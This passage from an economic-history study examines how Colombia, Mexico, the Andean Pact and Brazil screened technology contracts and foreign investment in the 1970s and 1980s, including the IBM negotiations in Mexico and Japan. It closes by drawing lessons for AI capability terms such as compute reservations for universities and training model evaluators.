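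The committee turned to restrictive clauses later. Until 1969 it had no adequate legal means of controlling them, which may be why 90 of the Colombian contracts in the sample still banned exports. Government action in 1970, and then Decision 24, gave it more power. In late 1970 and early 1971 it removed all the export bans, 90% of the tie-ins and 80% of the minimum-royalty guarantees from the contracts it negotiated. It also stopped licensees from paying the licensor's tax on royalties and set a maximum royalty rate for each industry.

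Nobody can observe what the parties would have agreed without the committee. A licensor that wanted 5% of sales and expected officials to cut its rate by 40% could ask for 8.3%. The committee would record a 40% cut, and the buyer would pay the same 5%. Official totals can also understate savings. A licensor that lowered its price before filing, to avoid trouble, saved the buyer money that appeared in no official total. Overstatement seems more likely in the early years, before lawyers knew what the committee would accept, and understatement may have mattered more later.

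Records of money actually paid would be a better test than the gap between request and approval. Peru kept some, and UNIDO published them in a brief assessment of the country's law. Gross royalties fell about 8%, from $12.4 million in 1972 to $11.4 million in 1973. The fall is encouraging because Peru's screening was then new, but royalties usually rise and fall with sales, and a single year's change proves little. Peruvian contracts also still contained many terms that Decision 24 was meant to remove. UNIDO's table lists 1,677 restrictive clauses in 404 agreements, about four in each.

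### Mexico's refusals

Mexico published more figures than its neighbours. Aguilar, the registry's director, gave the first set. Two business representatives, Camp and Rojas Magnon (1976), gave the next in *Recent Developments Under the Mexican Foreign Investment Law*, which reported the registry's progress to a committee of Mexican and American businessmen. Camp was a lawyer for the American retailer Sears, Roebuck. A 1978 UNIDO survey supplied two more totals. The table lists all the figures in order.

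| Period from early 1973 up to | Contracts decided | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 1974 | 857 | 274 | 32% |
| End of October 1974 | 1,508 | 258 | 17% |
| End of May 1975 | 2,200 | 600 | 27% |
| End of August 1975 | 3,692 | 1,219 | 33% |
| A later, undated count | about 4,600 | no figure | 35% |

Aguilar printed 37.6% for the first row, but 274 out of 857 is 32%. In the second row, refusals fall from 274 to 258, which is impossible for a running total. The most likely explanation is that the registry moved contracts from one column to the other when the parties amended them. By the spring of 1974, appeals had reversed only 15 decisions, but the parties had changed 130 contracts to fit the law, so a refusal was often one step in a negotiation.

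The refusal rate jumped after October 1974 because many old contracts came up for decision. In the next ten months the registry decided 2,184 contracts and refused 961 of them, or 44%. Firms had been given two years, ending early in 1975, to make their old contracts comply. During those ten months, more than 1,900 contracts that firms had previously filed only for information came in for a decision. Aguilar had sampled some of the old contracts and found worse terms in them than in the new ones, so the refusal rate could rise without officials becoming stricter.

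In UNIDO's later count, excluding majority-foreign subsidiaries raised the share of contracts refused over restrictive clauses to about 60%. UNIDO excluded them because such clauses have no practical importance between a parent company and its subsidiary. The registry's most visible work therefore concerned locally owned firms. For subsidiaries, officials had to rely on reducing the royalty.

Colombia's committee negotiated first and rejected what was left, while Mexico's registry often refused first and negotiated afterwards, so these numbers do not show that Mexico was twice as strict as Colombia.

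Argentina and Brazil are harder to judge. UNIDO's 1981 review has a chapter on how effective the agencies were, but for these two countries it gives only the criteria for approving contracts, not refusal rates or savings. Refusal rates would have missed much of the bargaining anyway. Argentina's 1974 law let firms ask the registry's advice on a deal before filing it, and INPI later required most Brazilian firms to do so. A firm that took the advice would not normally appear among the refusals.

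Mexico claimed many gains but did not put a value on them. Aguilar listed large savings of foreign exchange, cheaper goods, new export openings and better choice of equipment. Both UNIDO documents, from 1978 and 1981, give a longer list in almost identical words, adding higher tax receipts. None of the three gives a sum. The claims very probably come from the registry itself, so their repetition does not make them more credible.

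Camp and Rojas Magnon show more clearly how officials bargained over price. By 1975 the registry was approving royalties of 6% to 10% of sales for drugs, 2.5% to 5% for vehicles and light engineering, and 1% to 3% for food. Brill had reported nothing above 6% in early 1974, so either the policy had loosened or officials had begun to treat industries separately. The highest rates were for drugs, the industry where Colombian researchers had found the largest hidden payments. A higher open royalty could make sense if the companies charged honest prices for ingredients in return, but Camp and Rojas Magnon do not describe such an exchange.

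### Ways around the agencies

A parent company could still get money out of Colombia after a royalty cut without breaking any rule. Suppose Colombia's committee took $100 off a subsidiary's royalty, with the same tax rates as in the earlier example. If the subsidiary kept the money as profit, it would pay $40 in tax and could send the other $60 abroad as a dividend. If the parent instead raised the price of ingredients, it could use up the whole $100, and the treasury would collect about $9 in extra duty. The board conceded that either could happen. It did not divide the $8 million between subsidiaries and independent firms, so how much stayed in Colombia is unknown.

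Independent firms had another method. The board knew of cases in which licensor and licensee removed a clause from the contract to satisfy the committee but kept to it through an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement". The licensor could not enforce the promise in court, but it seldom needed to, because a licensee that broke it might wait a long time for the next improvement, spare part or renewal. Often the licensee had little wish to break it. A firm selling comfortably behind a tariff gives up very little by promising not to export and may prefer to keep its supplier happy, but the country loses exports it wanted.

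Suppliers disliked the ten-year limit because they worried about their secrets after the contract ended. Camp and Rojas Magnon suggested a separate non-disclosure agreement, which Mexican law did not require the parties to register. Such an agreement can be reasonable, but Mexico did not allow suppliers to stop buyers from using what they had learned, and the registry could not check for that restriction in an agreement it never saw.

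### Ten contracts a day

To catch such things, officials would have needed more time and information than they had. Mexico's registry decided 2,184 contracts in ten months, or about ten per working day, and each was supposed to receive a legal, an economic and a technical review. Aguilar had warned in 1974 that an agency cannot improvise competent technical staff or train them at short notice. A year later, according to Camp and Rojas Magnon, the staff wanted to spend more time auditing contracts already in force. Until then they had mostly judged what the parties wrote down and had much less chance to see what the parties did.

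Colombia's committee had a much lighter load, about 100 contracts a year, but the board thought its information "very inadequate". The most serious gap was that no one searched for other suppliers. The petrochemical figures suggest that rivals and engineering firms were ready to sell many of the same processes, and a single competing quotation could have helped a buyer more than arguing over whether 5% was too much. Buyers could have asked for quotations themselves. The board mentioned research on Indonesia, where manufacturers could have obtained the technology that came with foreign investment, but without the investment, if they had searched the world market.

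Mexico did better here. Its officials got some of their price comparisons from other governments, and they applied a "most favoured licensee" rule, under which a supplier generally could not charge a Mexican firm more than it charged a firm elsewhere. This gets round Arrow's paradox because officials need to know only what someone else paid for a process, not how it works. But suppliers' other contracts are private, so the rule works best between governments that share their files.

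The Andean countries had a small example of such sharing. Researchers compared the prices of 29 electronic products imported by Ecuador with the prices registered in Colombia. Sixteen cost Ecuador about the same, seven cost up to 75% more, and six cost about three times as much. The comparison was inexpensive and useful, but Colombia's electronics importers were overpaying by 6% to 69%, so a price that matched Colombia's could still be too high.

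### What the defenders could answer

The agencies' defenders did not claim that the system had no gaps. Wilner (1981), in *The Transfer of Technology to Latin America*, compared the state's role with consumer protection. Governments had decided that the direct and indirect costs of a technology should serve national development, whatever the private benefit to the firm that bought it. The comparison fits a small firm that signed a bad contract out of ignorance better than one that understood a clause and was content with it. In the second case, the agency was protecting the rest of the country from a bargain that suited both parties, which is closer to competition law, and it could not expect the firm to help uncover a secret promise.

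Defenders could also argue that evasion was a reason to supervise more than the contract. Wilner described how regulation had grown over the decades from controlling royalties to supervising the whole transaction, including its performance. Decision 24 had moved in that direction by directing each government to set up a system for monitoring the prices of inputs bought from foreign suppliers of technology or capital. The board expected monitoring to remove the price of standard goods from the negotiation, because a licensee could not agree to a price its government would not let it pay. For special goods with no world price, the board hoped to rely on local shareholders, who would have a reason to object when their company overpaid its foreign owner.

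American officials objected to splitting up the package. Wionczek (1981), in *El mundo subdesarrollado*, reports the views of Walter Lockwood, who represented the United States in the UN talks on a code of conduct. Lockwood argued that setting up a new plant is complicated and demands special knowledge and skill at every stage, including command of the process as a whole. A company that has built the same plant before may well do the job better than five separate suppliers. But a good package can still be expensive, and a buyer who asks for separate prices is free to buy the whole package anyway.

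The defenders' best argument is that the registry improved some contracts before firms filed them. UNIDO pointed out that the statistics missed the help many independent Mexican firms had received with new licences, because their contracts were already "clean" when they filed them. A manager who wanted to strike out an export ban could now truthfully tell the licensor that the registry would refuse it. One comparison suggests this was common. Mexican officials cited a total export ban as a ground for refusal 105 times in the first 2,200 contracts they examined, just under 5%. The researchers in Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru had found such a ban in 200 of 247 contracts. The samples differ, and Mexico's count omits contracts that firms amended after talking to officials, but the gap is too wide to be an accident of sampling. Lawyers had clearly changed what they wrote, though neither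 count would include unwritten promises.

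## Local capability terms

A licence without an export ban let a paint maker in Lima sell abroad, but the firm's chemists did not learn from it how to invent a better paint. Governments needed capability terms to build that skill. The Andean countries wanted local investors to buy into foreign companies, Brazil closed part of its computer market to foreign makers, and Mexico asked foreign computer makers to use local parts, export and do research.

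### Selling foreign firms to local owners

The Andean board argued in its study for UNCTAD that ownership of a company brings control as well as dividends. It expected local investors to gain more say in how the region used foreign technology as they bought into foreign subsidiaries.

The Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Decision 24* (1970) classified a company as national if nationals owned more than 80% of it, mixed if they owned 51% to 80%, and foreign if they owned less than 51%. A company with more local ownership also counted as foreign if officials judged that its local owners lacked a proportionate say in technical, financial and commercial management.

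Foreign companies founded from 1971 onwards had to offer shares to national investors, with first refusal for the state, until they became mixed. The minimum local share rose in stages:

| Stage | Colombia, Chile, Peru | Bolivia, Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 15% when production starts | 5% three years after production starts |
| One third of the agreed period | 30% | 10% |
| Two thirds of the agreed period | 45% | 35% |
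| End of the period | 51%, within 15 years | 51%, within 20 years |

In Bolivia and Ecuador, the two poorest members, the 20-year period did not start until two years after production began. Foreign companies already in the region had three years to sign an agreement and reach 15% local ownership, and had to reach 45% two thirds of the way through the conversion period.

In return, foreign companies that were becoming mixed could sell to other Andean members at the bloc's reduced tariffs, which were otherwise open only to national and mixed companies. A company that exported at least 80% of its output outside the region did not have to follow the schedule but lost the reduced tariffs.

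The economist Tironi, in *La Decision 24 sobre capitales extranjeros en el Grupo Andino*, defended the rule against critics who called it gradual expropriation. He argued that investors were paid for their shares and that a company with no interest in regional trade could decline to convert. Decision 24 clearly supports the second point for existing companies, which had to convert only if they "wished" to enjoy the tariff benefits. The article on new companies has no such wording, although the penalty for breaking an agreement was still only the loss of those benefits.

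Tironi also showed how a foreign owner could comply without selling any of its shares and still keep control. If a company with $10 million of foreign capital expands by raising about $10.4 million from local investors, those investors hold 51%. If their 51% is split among several of them, the foreign owner's 49% is still the largest single block and may be enough to control the company.

The local ownership rule did not reliably build skill, and better drafting could not easily have fixed this. A share register shows who owns a company, but not who chooses the production process or who understands it. The agreements also had to provide for local participation in management, including technical management. That clause came closest to building skill, but it was also the hardest to check. A local bank that bought 51% of a profitable factory protected by a high tariff had little reason to ask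 the factory's engineers to learn more.

Few companies can have reached the end of the schedule while it was in force. The code took effect in mid-1971, so an existing company in Peru or Colombia could take until mid-1986 to reach 51%, and a company that opened in Lima in 1975 would have had until 1990. But Chile left the bloc in 1976, and the milder *Decision 220* replaced the whole code in 1987. The next code, the Andean Community's *Decision No. 291* of 1991, has chapters on investors' rights and on importing technology but none on selling shares to nationals.

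Decision 24 also promised a more directly useful measure, a programme to produce technology in the region and adapt imported technology. Governments were to approve it by 30 November 1972. It would offer tax benefits, direct savings into research centres, and promote exports of goods made with local technology. Governments would also favour these goods in their own purchases. The commission could also propose taxes on products whose makers paid royalties for a foreign brand name while using technology that anyone could get.

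The governments missed the date. In 1974 they adopted a general technology policy and a few joint research projects, including work on copper processing and tropical timber, but these fell well short of the system the code had described. The ownership rule cost governments almost nothing because private investors paid for the shares, whereas research centres needed public money every year. There was also less local invention to favour than the plan assumed. According to figures the board published, Chileans received 34.5% of new patents in Chile in 1937 and 5.5% in 1967.

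### Brazil reserves a market

Brazil went further than any of its neighbours, but only in the computer industry. According to Helena's *A indústria de computadores*, the idea came partly from the navy, which had paid for electronic prototypes since the mid-1960s and in the early 1970s backed a plan to build a Brazilian computer. Engineers in universities and state companies took it up. Marques, one of those engineers, describes the result in *Minicomputadores brasileiros nos anos 1970* (2003) as a democratic policy under a dictatorship.

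Brazil's policy was a market reserve, a rule that only Brazilian-owned firms could supply certain products. In 1977 the government chose a few firms to make minicomputers, cupboard-sized machines that a factory or bank branch could afford. IBM began making its own model in Brazil anyway and sought customers for it, but the government refused to allow it. IBM and its American rival Burroughs could still make mainframes, the much larger machines that head offices used. An informatics law of 1984 wrote the reserve into law for eight years, by which time it also covered personal computers and many parts and accessories.

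Brazilian firms got their first minicomputer designs mostly by licence from smaller foreign makers, which had less to lose in Brazil than IBM did. Officials expected the Brazilian firms to license a design once and develop the next generation themselves, but *Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990* (Beck 2012) lists another round of licences in 1984, for more powerful machines called superminis. Personal computer makers needed no licence because they could reverse-engineer and copy an Apple or IBM machine, and practically every personal computer made in Brazil was a clone of a foreign design.

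Brazilian firms made 614 microcomputers in 1980 and 183,056 in 1986, according to government figures collected by Luzio and Greenstein (1993) in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*. Ten firms made about four fifths of them.

The two economists then asked how much this had cost buyers. Brazilian and American computers differed in memory, disks and processors, so the economists used hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to a price. This let them compare prices for the same machine in both countries. Their Brazilian data were about 2,500 prices for 513 models, printed in a São Paulo newspaper between 1984 and 1992. For the United States, they relied on an earlier hedonic study.

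They concluded that a similar computer cost 70% to 100% more in Brazil. In 1985 Brazilian buyers got the value for money that Americans had gotten in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years. In some years, however, their own figures show a smaller price gap. The American price was 53% of the Brazilian one in 1984 and 79% in 1988, so the Brazilian machine was 87% more expensive in 1984 but only 27% more expensive in 1988. They converted prices at the official exchange rate, which the government froze for part of 1986 and again in early 1989, so no single year's figure is very reliable.

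From the price gap they estimated how much better off buyers would have been with free imports:

Loss to buyers = k × S × (1 + e × k ÷ 2)

Here S is spending on legal Brazilian machines, k is the fraction by which the price would have fallen, and e measures how strongly demand responds to price. The estimate uses 1.5 for e, from American data. In 1984 buyers spent $126.5 million and k was 0.466, which gives a loss of about $79.6 million. From 1984 to 1988 the loss totaled $716 million, or 33% of what buyers spent. The published version, Luzio and Greenstein (1995), puts the loss at nearly 20%.

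Even the lower figure is a lot to pay for an industry that copied its products. The authors thought they had underestimated the cost, since they left out the losses to factories and offices that worked less well with old computers. But part of what buyers lost, perhaps as much as half by the authors' rough reasoning, went to Brazilian firms. The estimate also excludes the value of what the engineers learned, though that learning was the purpose of the policy.

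Computers were expensive partly because the policy made manufacturers buy parts from other protected Brazilian industries, whose transistors, capacitors and picture tubes cost two to five times the world price. Individuals could avoid these prices by buying smuggled computers, which by one estimate made up 65% of the personal computer market in 1991. Large companies and public offices could not, because inspectors could easily raid them, so the organisations whose efficiency mattered most to the economy had to buy the expensive legal machines.

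### What the policy left behind

Fernando Collor won the presidency on a promise to end the reserve, after years of complaints from Brazilian users and a US trade case against the policy. Protection ended in 1992. Luzio and Greenstein found that the quality-adjusted dollar price of Brazilian computers fell by about 4.6% a quarter up to 1990 and by about 15% a quarter after that. Some of the faster decline was probably overdue efficiency gains, and some was firms cutting prices to stay in business while their customers waited for imports.

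Most of the hardware makers then collapsed. The industry lost more than 55% of its jobs, according to Brazilian economist Paulo Tigre, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Firms Flood Market, Making Local Industry Reel*. Luzio and Greenstein add that many engineers who kept their jobs went into sales for joint ventures with multinationals.

Brazilian firms had done their most original work in banking. High inflation made slow payments expensive for banks, so Brazilian banks wanted terminals and networks that foreign makers did not offer ready-made. Tigre said that foreign firms discontinued this research when they took over the market. Many projects did end that way, but Itautec, which belonged to the owners of the Itaú bank, made computers and cash machines for two more decades, until it sold control of its bank-machine business to the Japanese company Oki in 2013. Beck also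 found that a few national firms kept going while most failed, and credits the survivors' strategy and skill more than the policy, which had protected the failed firms equally.

The skills that lasted were mostly in solving local problems for demanding local customers. Engineers also learned a lot from copying personal computers, but the product changed every couple of years and foreign factories made it by the million.

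### Mexico and IBM

Mexico's 1981 computer programme was less ambitious than Brazil's, because smuggling across the American border would have undermined any policy that left buyers with expensive, outdated machines for long. It admitted foreign companies on conditions. Microcomputer makers had to take a Mexican majority partner and source at least 35% of the machine, by a weighted formula, from Mexico in the first year and 45% in the third. They also had to spend 6% of sales on research, train Mexican staff, earn back a rising share of their import bill through exports, and charge no more than 10% to 15% above the American list price. Those that complied got import permits, cheap credit and preference in government purchasing.

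Apple and Hewlett-Packard accepted minority stakes in joint ventures. In March 1984, IBM offered to spend $6.6 million expanding its Guadalajara factory and to make 603,000 personal computers there in five years, nearly all for export, but it insisted on full ownership.

Beck, who interviewed officials and company managers in 1987, describes disagreement within the government. José Warman was enforcing the joint-venture rule at the trade and industry ministry while Adolfo Hegewisch, in another office there, was inviting foreign companies to invest with majority ownership. IBM pointed out that the programme lacked the force of law because the government had never published it in its official gazette. Warman complained that the company played one department off against another. The association of Mexican computer makers, which then included Apple and Hewlett-Packard, took out newspaper advertisements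 defending the programme.

The national commission on foreign investment unanimously rejected IBM's offer in January 1985. On 22 July President Miguel de la Madrid met the American secretary of state, George Shultz, with the IBM case on the agenda, and two days later the government accepted a revised offer without sending it back to the commission. Mexico badly needed credit and oil prices were falling. Beck thinks American pressure probably hastened a decision the president already favoured.

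The government announced that it had driven a hard bargain. Beck compared the announcement with IBM's original offer and with what followed:

| Term | First offer, 1984 | Announced, July 1985 | Position by 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's ownership | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Personal computers made | 603,000 in five years | 603,000 in five years | About 5,000 after 18 months |
| Exports | 92% of output | 92% of output | None; first exports expected in 1988 |
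| Local content | 35–50% after four years | 51–82% | 25% in 1986, then lower |
| Price above US level | No limit | 15% | 40–75% |
| Investment | $6.6 million | $91 million | $25–40 million, on a generous count |

The $91 million seems to have surprised people inside IBM. Beck could trace $6.6 million for the factory, $11 million for a semiconductor centre and $3 million for developing suppliers, plus about $9 million a year that IBM already spent on local research. Beck's figures end less than two years into a five-year deal, so they are a fair test of local content and price but an early test of exports.

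The exports and jobs did eventually arrive. *Impacts of Economic Integration on the Computer Sector in Mexico* (Dedrick, Kraemer and Palacios, 1999) reports that IBM, Hewlett-Packard and the Taiwanese company Acer all expanded production in Mexico during the 1990s, and that foreign contract manufacturers followed and created thousands of jobs. But Mexico had dropped its targets for local content, exports and research in 1990, and the companies came for cheap labour, capable engineers and tariff-free access to the United States. They imported most of their parts and rarely bought from Mexican suppliers, and many Mexican computer makers went out of business. IBM had therefore done roughly what it would have wanted to do anyway, and the terms that went against its interests made little lasting difference.

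The semiconductor centre is a partial exception. It opened in Guadalajara in November 1988 and worked with local universities to train engineers in chip design. Uribe del Águila, in *Making Innovation in the Mexican Silicon Valley*, treats it as a place of real learning but asks who gained. Its engineers adapted to the needs of global supply chains, and the flexible working methods that spread through the region came with outsourced labour and weaker rights for assembly workers. Guadalajara did remain part of IBM's business, and Mexico Business News' *IBM Marks 50 Years in Guadalajara, Driving Mexico's Tech Growth* (2025) describes the former factory as a regional centre for cloud and AI services.

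The deal did the most damage to Mexico's own programme. Within a year Apple and Hewlett-Packard moved to buy out their Mexican partners, promising exports in return, as IBM had. Both said they had taken partners only because the government insisted. Warman knew of planned investments that companies dropped after the decision, partly because they feared IBM and partly because the rules were no longer clear.

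### What Japan's ministry had

Around 1960 IBM made a similar demand in Japan, where it wanted to make computers through a wholly owned subsidiary. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) controlled foreign companies' access to production licences and, with the finance ministry, to foreign exchange. It let IBM keep full ownership, but only after IBM agreed to license its basic computer patents to Japanese manufacturers for a royalty of no more than 5%. MITI also kept an informal say over how many machines IBM made and sold there. By 1979 the Japanese manufacturer Fujitsu had higher computer sales in Japan than IBM.

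MITI's term only helped companies that already had most of what they needed, because a patent licence does not give a firm the drawings, the factory or the experience. Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu were large electrical and telephone equipment makers with their own laboratories, and several had built computers in the 1950s. Most of them bought further know-how from IBM's American competitors. Economists call the ability to recognise, absorb and use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity", and a country generally has to build it before making a bargain that depends on it.

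In 1972 Mexico's national science council counted only 3,665 research technicians in the entire country and estimated spending on innovation at 0.3% of national output. *Dependencia Theory and Innovation in Mexico* (Armstrong 1990) uses these figures to argue that foreign companies were never the main obstacle, and that limits on foreign patents could not produce inventors in a country with so few. The figures make that argument persuasive. Armstrong's deeper explanation, that Mexico relied on government compulsion where other societies relied on markets, is less persuasive because Japan's government in 1960 also decided who could import what.

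The form of the demand also mattered. IBM met Japan's terms by signing the licences, and companies that wanted to beat it then did the work of using the patents. In Mexico, the promised suppliers, exports and low prices all depended on what IBM did over the next five years, and the officials who might have pressed the company had just lost the argument inside their own ministry. Brazil's agency, backed by an import ban, held firm against IBM for a long time, but a united government was not enough without strong firms.

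Writers on Japan often also cite export discipline, the practice of helping only firms that can sell abroad, where no ministry can protect them from a better product. This explanation fits the wider Japanese economy better than the computer industry, since Japanese makers sold few computers abroad in the 1960s. But they competed with IBM at home, and they knew from the early 1970s that the government planned to open the market. Brazilian computer makers hardly exported at all, and buyers of small machines could legally choose only among Brazilian clones.

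Japan is also a mixed success. The state paid for much of the computer industry through subsidised research and a rental company that bought the manufacturers' machines. In 1982 American prosecutors charged employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric with trying to buy secrets stolen from IBM, so more than twenty years after the patent deal some of Japan's strongest firms were still trying to find out IBM's plans.

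### Capability terms for AI

In AI, the nearest equivalent of IBM's factory is a data centre. A government might require a developer to build one in the country as a condition of selling to public bodies. The project would be good publicity, but the chips would be imported and the centre would need only a small staff. It would do more for local skill if the developer had to reserve part of the computing power. If a hypothetical centre with 20,000 chips reserved 5% for universities, they would have 1,000 chips all year, or about 8.8 million chip-hours. That is enough to train models of useful size and learn from mistakes. An official can check the hours in the usage logs, which is much easier than checking whether a shareholder takes part in technical management.

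It would cost less to train evaluators, people who can test what a model does, find its failures and judge a developer's account of them. Without them, an AI regulator would be as badly placed as Colombia's royalty committee was. Most of what evaluators learn on one company's model also applies to the next company's. They may leave for better-paid jobs with the developers, so a state would need to pay for permanent posts as well as courses.

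Joint research can teach local researchers a lot, but only if they do the difficult part. Apple's and Hewlett-Packard's joint ventures in Mexico were partnerships only on paper, and the two companies ended them as soon as the rules allowed. A developer could satisfy a loosely written research term by paying a university to collect text in a local language or grade a model's answers. A better term would specify which experiments local staff will run, on what computers, and who may publish the results. Developers have the strongest reason to withhold the methods they use to train their best models, and handing over the weights would not reveal those methods.

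Some governments prefer building their own model to asking for one. Latam-GPT is a language model for Latin America, coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence with institutions elsewhere in the region. Its builders took an open-weight model from the American company Meta and trained it further on text from Latin America. This is closer to the approach of Brazil's clone makers than to Decision 24, though it requires no reverse engineering.

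The people who work on such a model learn to gather and clean data, run a large training job and measure the result. They learn less about designing a frontier model, because Meta's engineers made the design choices. Brazil's experience suggests that the model may not catch up with the best foreign products, because foreign companies keep improving theirs. But Latam-GPT avoids the most expensive part of Brazil's policy, which passed the cost on to every buyer of a computer. No bank or hospital has to use Latam-GPT, so the cost falls on the institutions that fund its training. That would change if governments required public offices to use a regional model that was clearly worse than the alternatives.

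A local AI industry probably has its best chance where Brazil's bank engineers found theirs, in work that foreign companies do badly because few of their customers need it. Indigenous languages, local law and public health service records are plausible candidates. A government that wants these terms to produce a lasting industry would do well to find a demanding customer first.

How closely an importing state's position resembles Japan's depends on the skill it wants to acquire. Brazil, India and South Korea have software companies and computer science departments that could absorb a great deal of technical knowledge. Many smaller countries could train evaluators and adapt open-weight models, but have no firm with the chips and money to apply a frontier developer's training methods. In those countries, nobody would benefit from a demand modelled on MITI's patent licences.

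Any government could create a single agency to bargain over AI, but few have done so. The digital ministry may want safety tests, the economy ministry a data centre, and the health ministry a cheap contract by the end of the year. A developer can then negotiate with whichever office wants it most, as IBM did in Mexico. In Decision 24, the Andean governments promised to exchange information on the terms they had granted, so that each could ask for as much as its neighbours had obtained. Governments could do the same with AI contracts, unless they sign secrecy clauses that prevent it.

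Governments can hold the firms they support to a performance standard more easily in AI than they could in computers. A Brazilian firm in 1986 could not readily test its supplier's machine against the latest American one, but anyone can quickly compare a regional AI model with a foreign one by asking both the same questions in Portuguese or Quechua. A government could publish such a comparison every year and make further funding depend on the gap. Mexico's 1981 programme included a similar test in its price rule, but officials then let IBM charge at least 40% more than it did in the United States.

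## Why the regimes were abandoned

In February 1971, weeks after the Andean governments adopted Decision 24, the Council of the Americas, a lobby of American investors, sent them a long critique predicting that the code would seriously discourage new foreign investment and in many cases end it. The governments dismantled most of the code between 1987 and 1991, and Mexico and Brazil removed most of their own controls at about the same time. Perhaps the governments gave in because investors stayed away, as the council had predicted. But the Andean countries had also applied the code unevenly, the debt crisis of the 1980s had left the region short of money, and the United States was threatening tariffs.

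### Whether investors stayed away

In 1976, Tironi checked the council's prediction. In Colombia, which had the fullest figures, yearly foreign investment in factories averaged $12.7 million in 1968–70 and $22 million in 1971–73, a rise of almost 75%. For the whole region, the only consistent series covered American companies. Their manufacturing capital in the Andean countries, excluding Venezuela, grew by about $14 million a year from 1967 to 1970 and $46 million a year from 1971 to 1974.

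These are book values, so they include profits that companies kept in the region. Decision 24 limited the profit a company could send home each year to 14% of its registered investment, so part of the growth may be money that the owners would rather have withdrawn. Spending on buildings and equipment is a better measure of companies' commitment. It rose 11%, from $114 million a year to $127 million, but American consumer prices rose about 22% between the same two periods, so real spending fell by roughly 9%. The companies expected to spend $168 million in 1975, which would have returned real spending to about its old level.

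American investment paused in Colombia in 1971 and 1972, while lawyers disputed whether the government had adopted the code legally, and in Venezuela in 1972 and 1973, when companies did not yet know how the government would apply it. Investment recovered in both countries. In Chile, the government authorised about $70 million of foreign manufacturing projects between late 1973 and late 1975, about $40 million of it in the last three months, after the government had agreed to follow the code's main rules. Tironi concluded that long-term investors prefer strict rules that last to generous ones that the next government may repeal. Three episodes are not much evidence, and authorised projects do not always go ahead, but the argument is plausible for a factory that takes ten years to pay for itself.

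*U.S. Direct Investment in South America's Andean Common Market* (Staats, 1977), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found instead that American investment of every kind in Chile, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela fell from $4.6 billion in 1965 to $3.6 billion in 1974, then recovered to $4.2 billion in 1975. Tironi's manufacturing figures left out the mines and oil wells that the governments were taking over. Chile and Peru expropriated American copper companies, and on 1 January 1976 Venezuela nationalised its oil industry, including American holdings worth $861 million. Decision 24 let each member write its own rules for such industries, so the code had little to do with these losses. Total American investment had also fallen to $4.3 billion by 1970, before the code took effect.

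Staats wrote that nobody could accurately measure the code's effect separately, because the world economy had turned down in 1973 and several Andean governments were unstable. American companies disliked the restrictions, and most had decided to wait and see. Competitors from other countries seemed to be more accepted because they were more willing to enter joint ventures and offered better financing. Tironi also thought that European and Japanese companies objected less. If so, American figures understate the investment the region received.

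Mexico opened its registry in 1973, the same year it set up a commission to screen foreign investment. According to Camp and Rojas Magnon, foreign direct investment averaged $200 million a year in 1970–72, then rose to $287 million in 1973 and $362 million in 1974. They attribute the low investment before 1973 to the investment law, which did not take effect until that year. If they are right, companies were holding back in anticipation, and some of the later rise was postponed spending. The commission also approved most proposals, 201 of the 249 it had ruled on by October 1975, and occasionally let a new company be wholly foreign-owned if the company brought special advantages.

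These comparisons all measure a country against its own past, so they can't separate the effects of the rules from those of other changes at the time. Investment in Ecuador boomed in almost every industry after the country found oil, which would have made Decision 24 look successful whatever the code contained. Mexico had a much larger home market than any Andean country and a border with the United States. Still, the ban on royalties between subsidiary and parent and the duty to sell shares did not produce the collapse that the council had predicted. After more than a decade of the code, *The Andean Foreign Investment Code's Impact on Multinational Enterprises* (Grosse, 1983) found that it had had "some significant influence" on what multinationals did in the region. Companies can change how they own a factory, or what technology they send to it, and still invest.

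### Chile leaves

Chile's armed forces seized power in September 1973. Four months later the finance minister announced a programme of tariff cuts, and in 1974 Decree Law 600 set separate rules for foreign investors that did not require them to sell shares to Chileans. Chile was still bound by the Andean Pact's Decision 24, which required new foreign companies to sell shares to local investors.

Sáez (2023), in *Chile y la integración regional en cincuenta años*, identifies three conflicts between Chile and its partners, over Decision 24, the common tariff on goods from outside the bloc, and the allocation of industries. The Andean tariff proposal of December 1975 had rates of up to 75% and an average of 35%, while Chile had already set itself a range of 10% to 35% with an average of 20%. The partners also planned to divide whole industries among the members, whereas Chile's new economic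 team wanted prices and private companies to decide who made what.

The Chilean government hoped that other members would accept its view, but they did not. In early September 1976, Ffrench-Davis reported in *Pacto Andino y Libre Comercio* that the other five had agreed on both tariffs and foreign investment. The five demanded that Chile revise Decree Law 600, according to the news agency IPS, and Chile refused and left on 30 October.

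Chile would probably have left the Andean Pact even without Decision 24. By 1979 it had a uniform tariff of 10%, which was incompatible with any version of the Andean plan. The remaining five members kept the code's main structure for another eleven years after Chile left, but they raised the limit on profits sent abroad from 14% to 20% of registered investment, and the share that companies could reinvest without approval from 5% to 7%. Staats expected large changes to become less likely without Chile, because no other member was pressing for them as hard.

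### Five countries, five versions of one code

The Andean governments wanted common rules partly to avoid outbidding each other for foreign companies. But the code contained many exceptions, and Staats found that each country used them to fit its own politics. Colombia and Venezuela did not fully apply the code until 1973, and Peru also required companies to share ownership with their workers. In 1976 some countries' systems for recording foreign investment were still not fully working. Mytelka's *Regulating Direct Foreign Investment and Technology Transfer in the Andean Group* (1977) traced the code partly to a rising class of national business owners in certain member countries. Not every country had such a group to defend the rules once they were law.

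The share-selling rule did give countries some protection against a lenient neighbour. Suppose Peru charged a 40% tariff on tyres from outside the bloc and 10% on tyres from Andean companies. If Ecuador excused a foreign tyre maker from selling shares to Ecuadoreans, Peru could still charge 40% on that company's tyres. Tironi pointed out that this left enforcement to the importing country, which had every reason to apply the rule.

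But the threat worked only if companies valued sales to neighbouring countries, and for most of them the regional market hardly existed. By 1977 the governments had approved just three of the programmes that were to divide up industries. A study for the US State Department found that only about 27% of trade within the bloc was subject to the planned tariff cuts, and most of that was unprocessed food and raw materials. Under the code, a foreign manufacturer had to give up majority ownership in return for access to a market of several countries, but in practice it could sell freely in only one.

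No border check applied to technology contracts. If an agency in one country let a licensor keep a tie-in, officials in another country could not tell from the finished goods. A licensor that disliked the terms in Bogotá could also try a firm in Quito.

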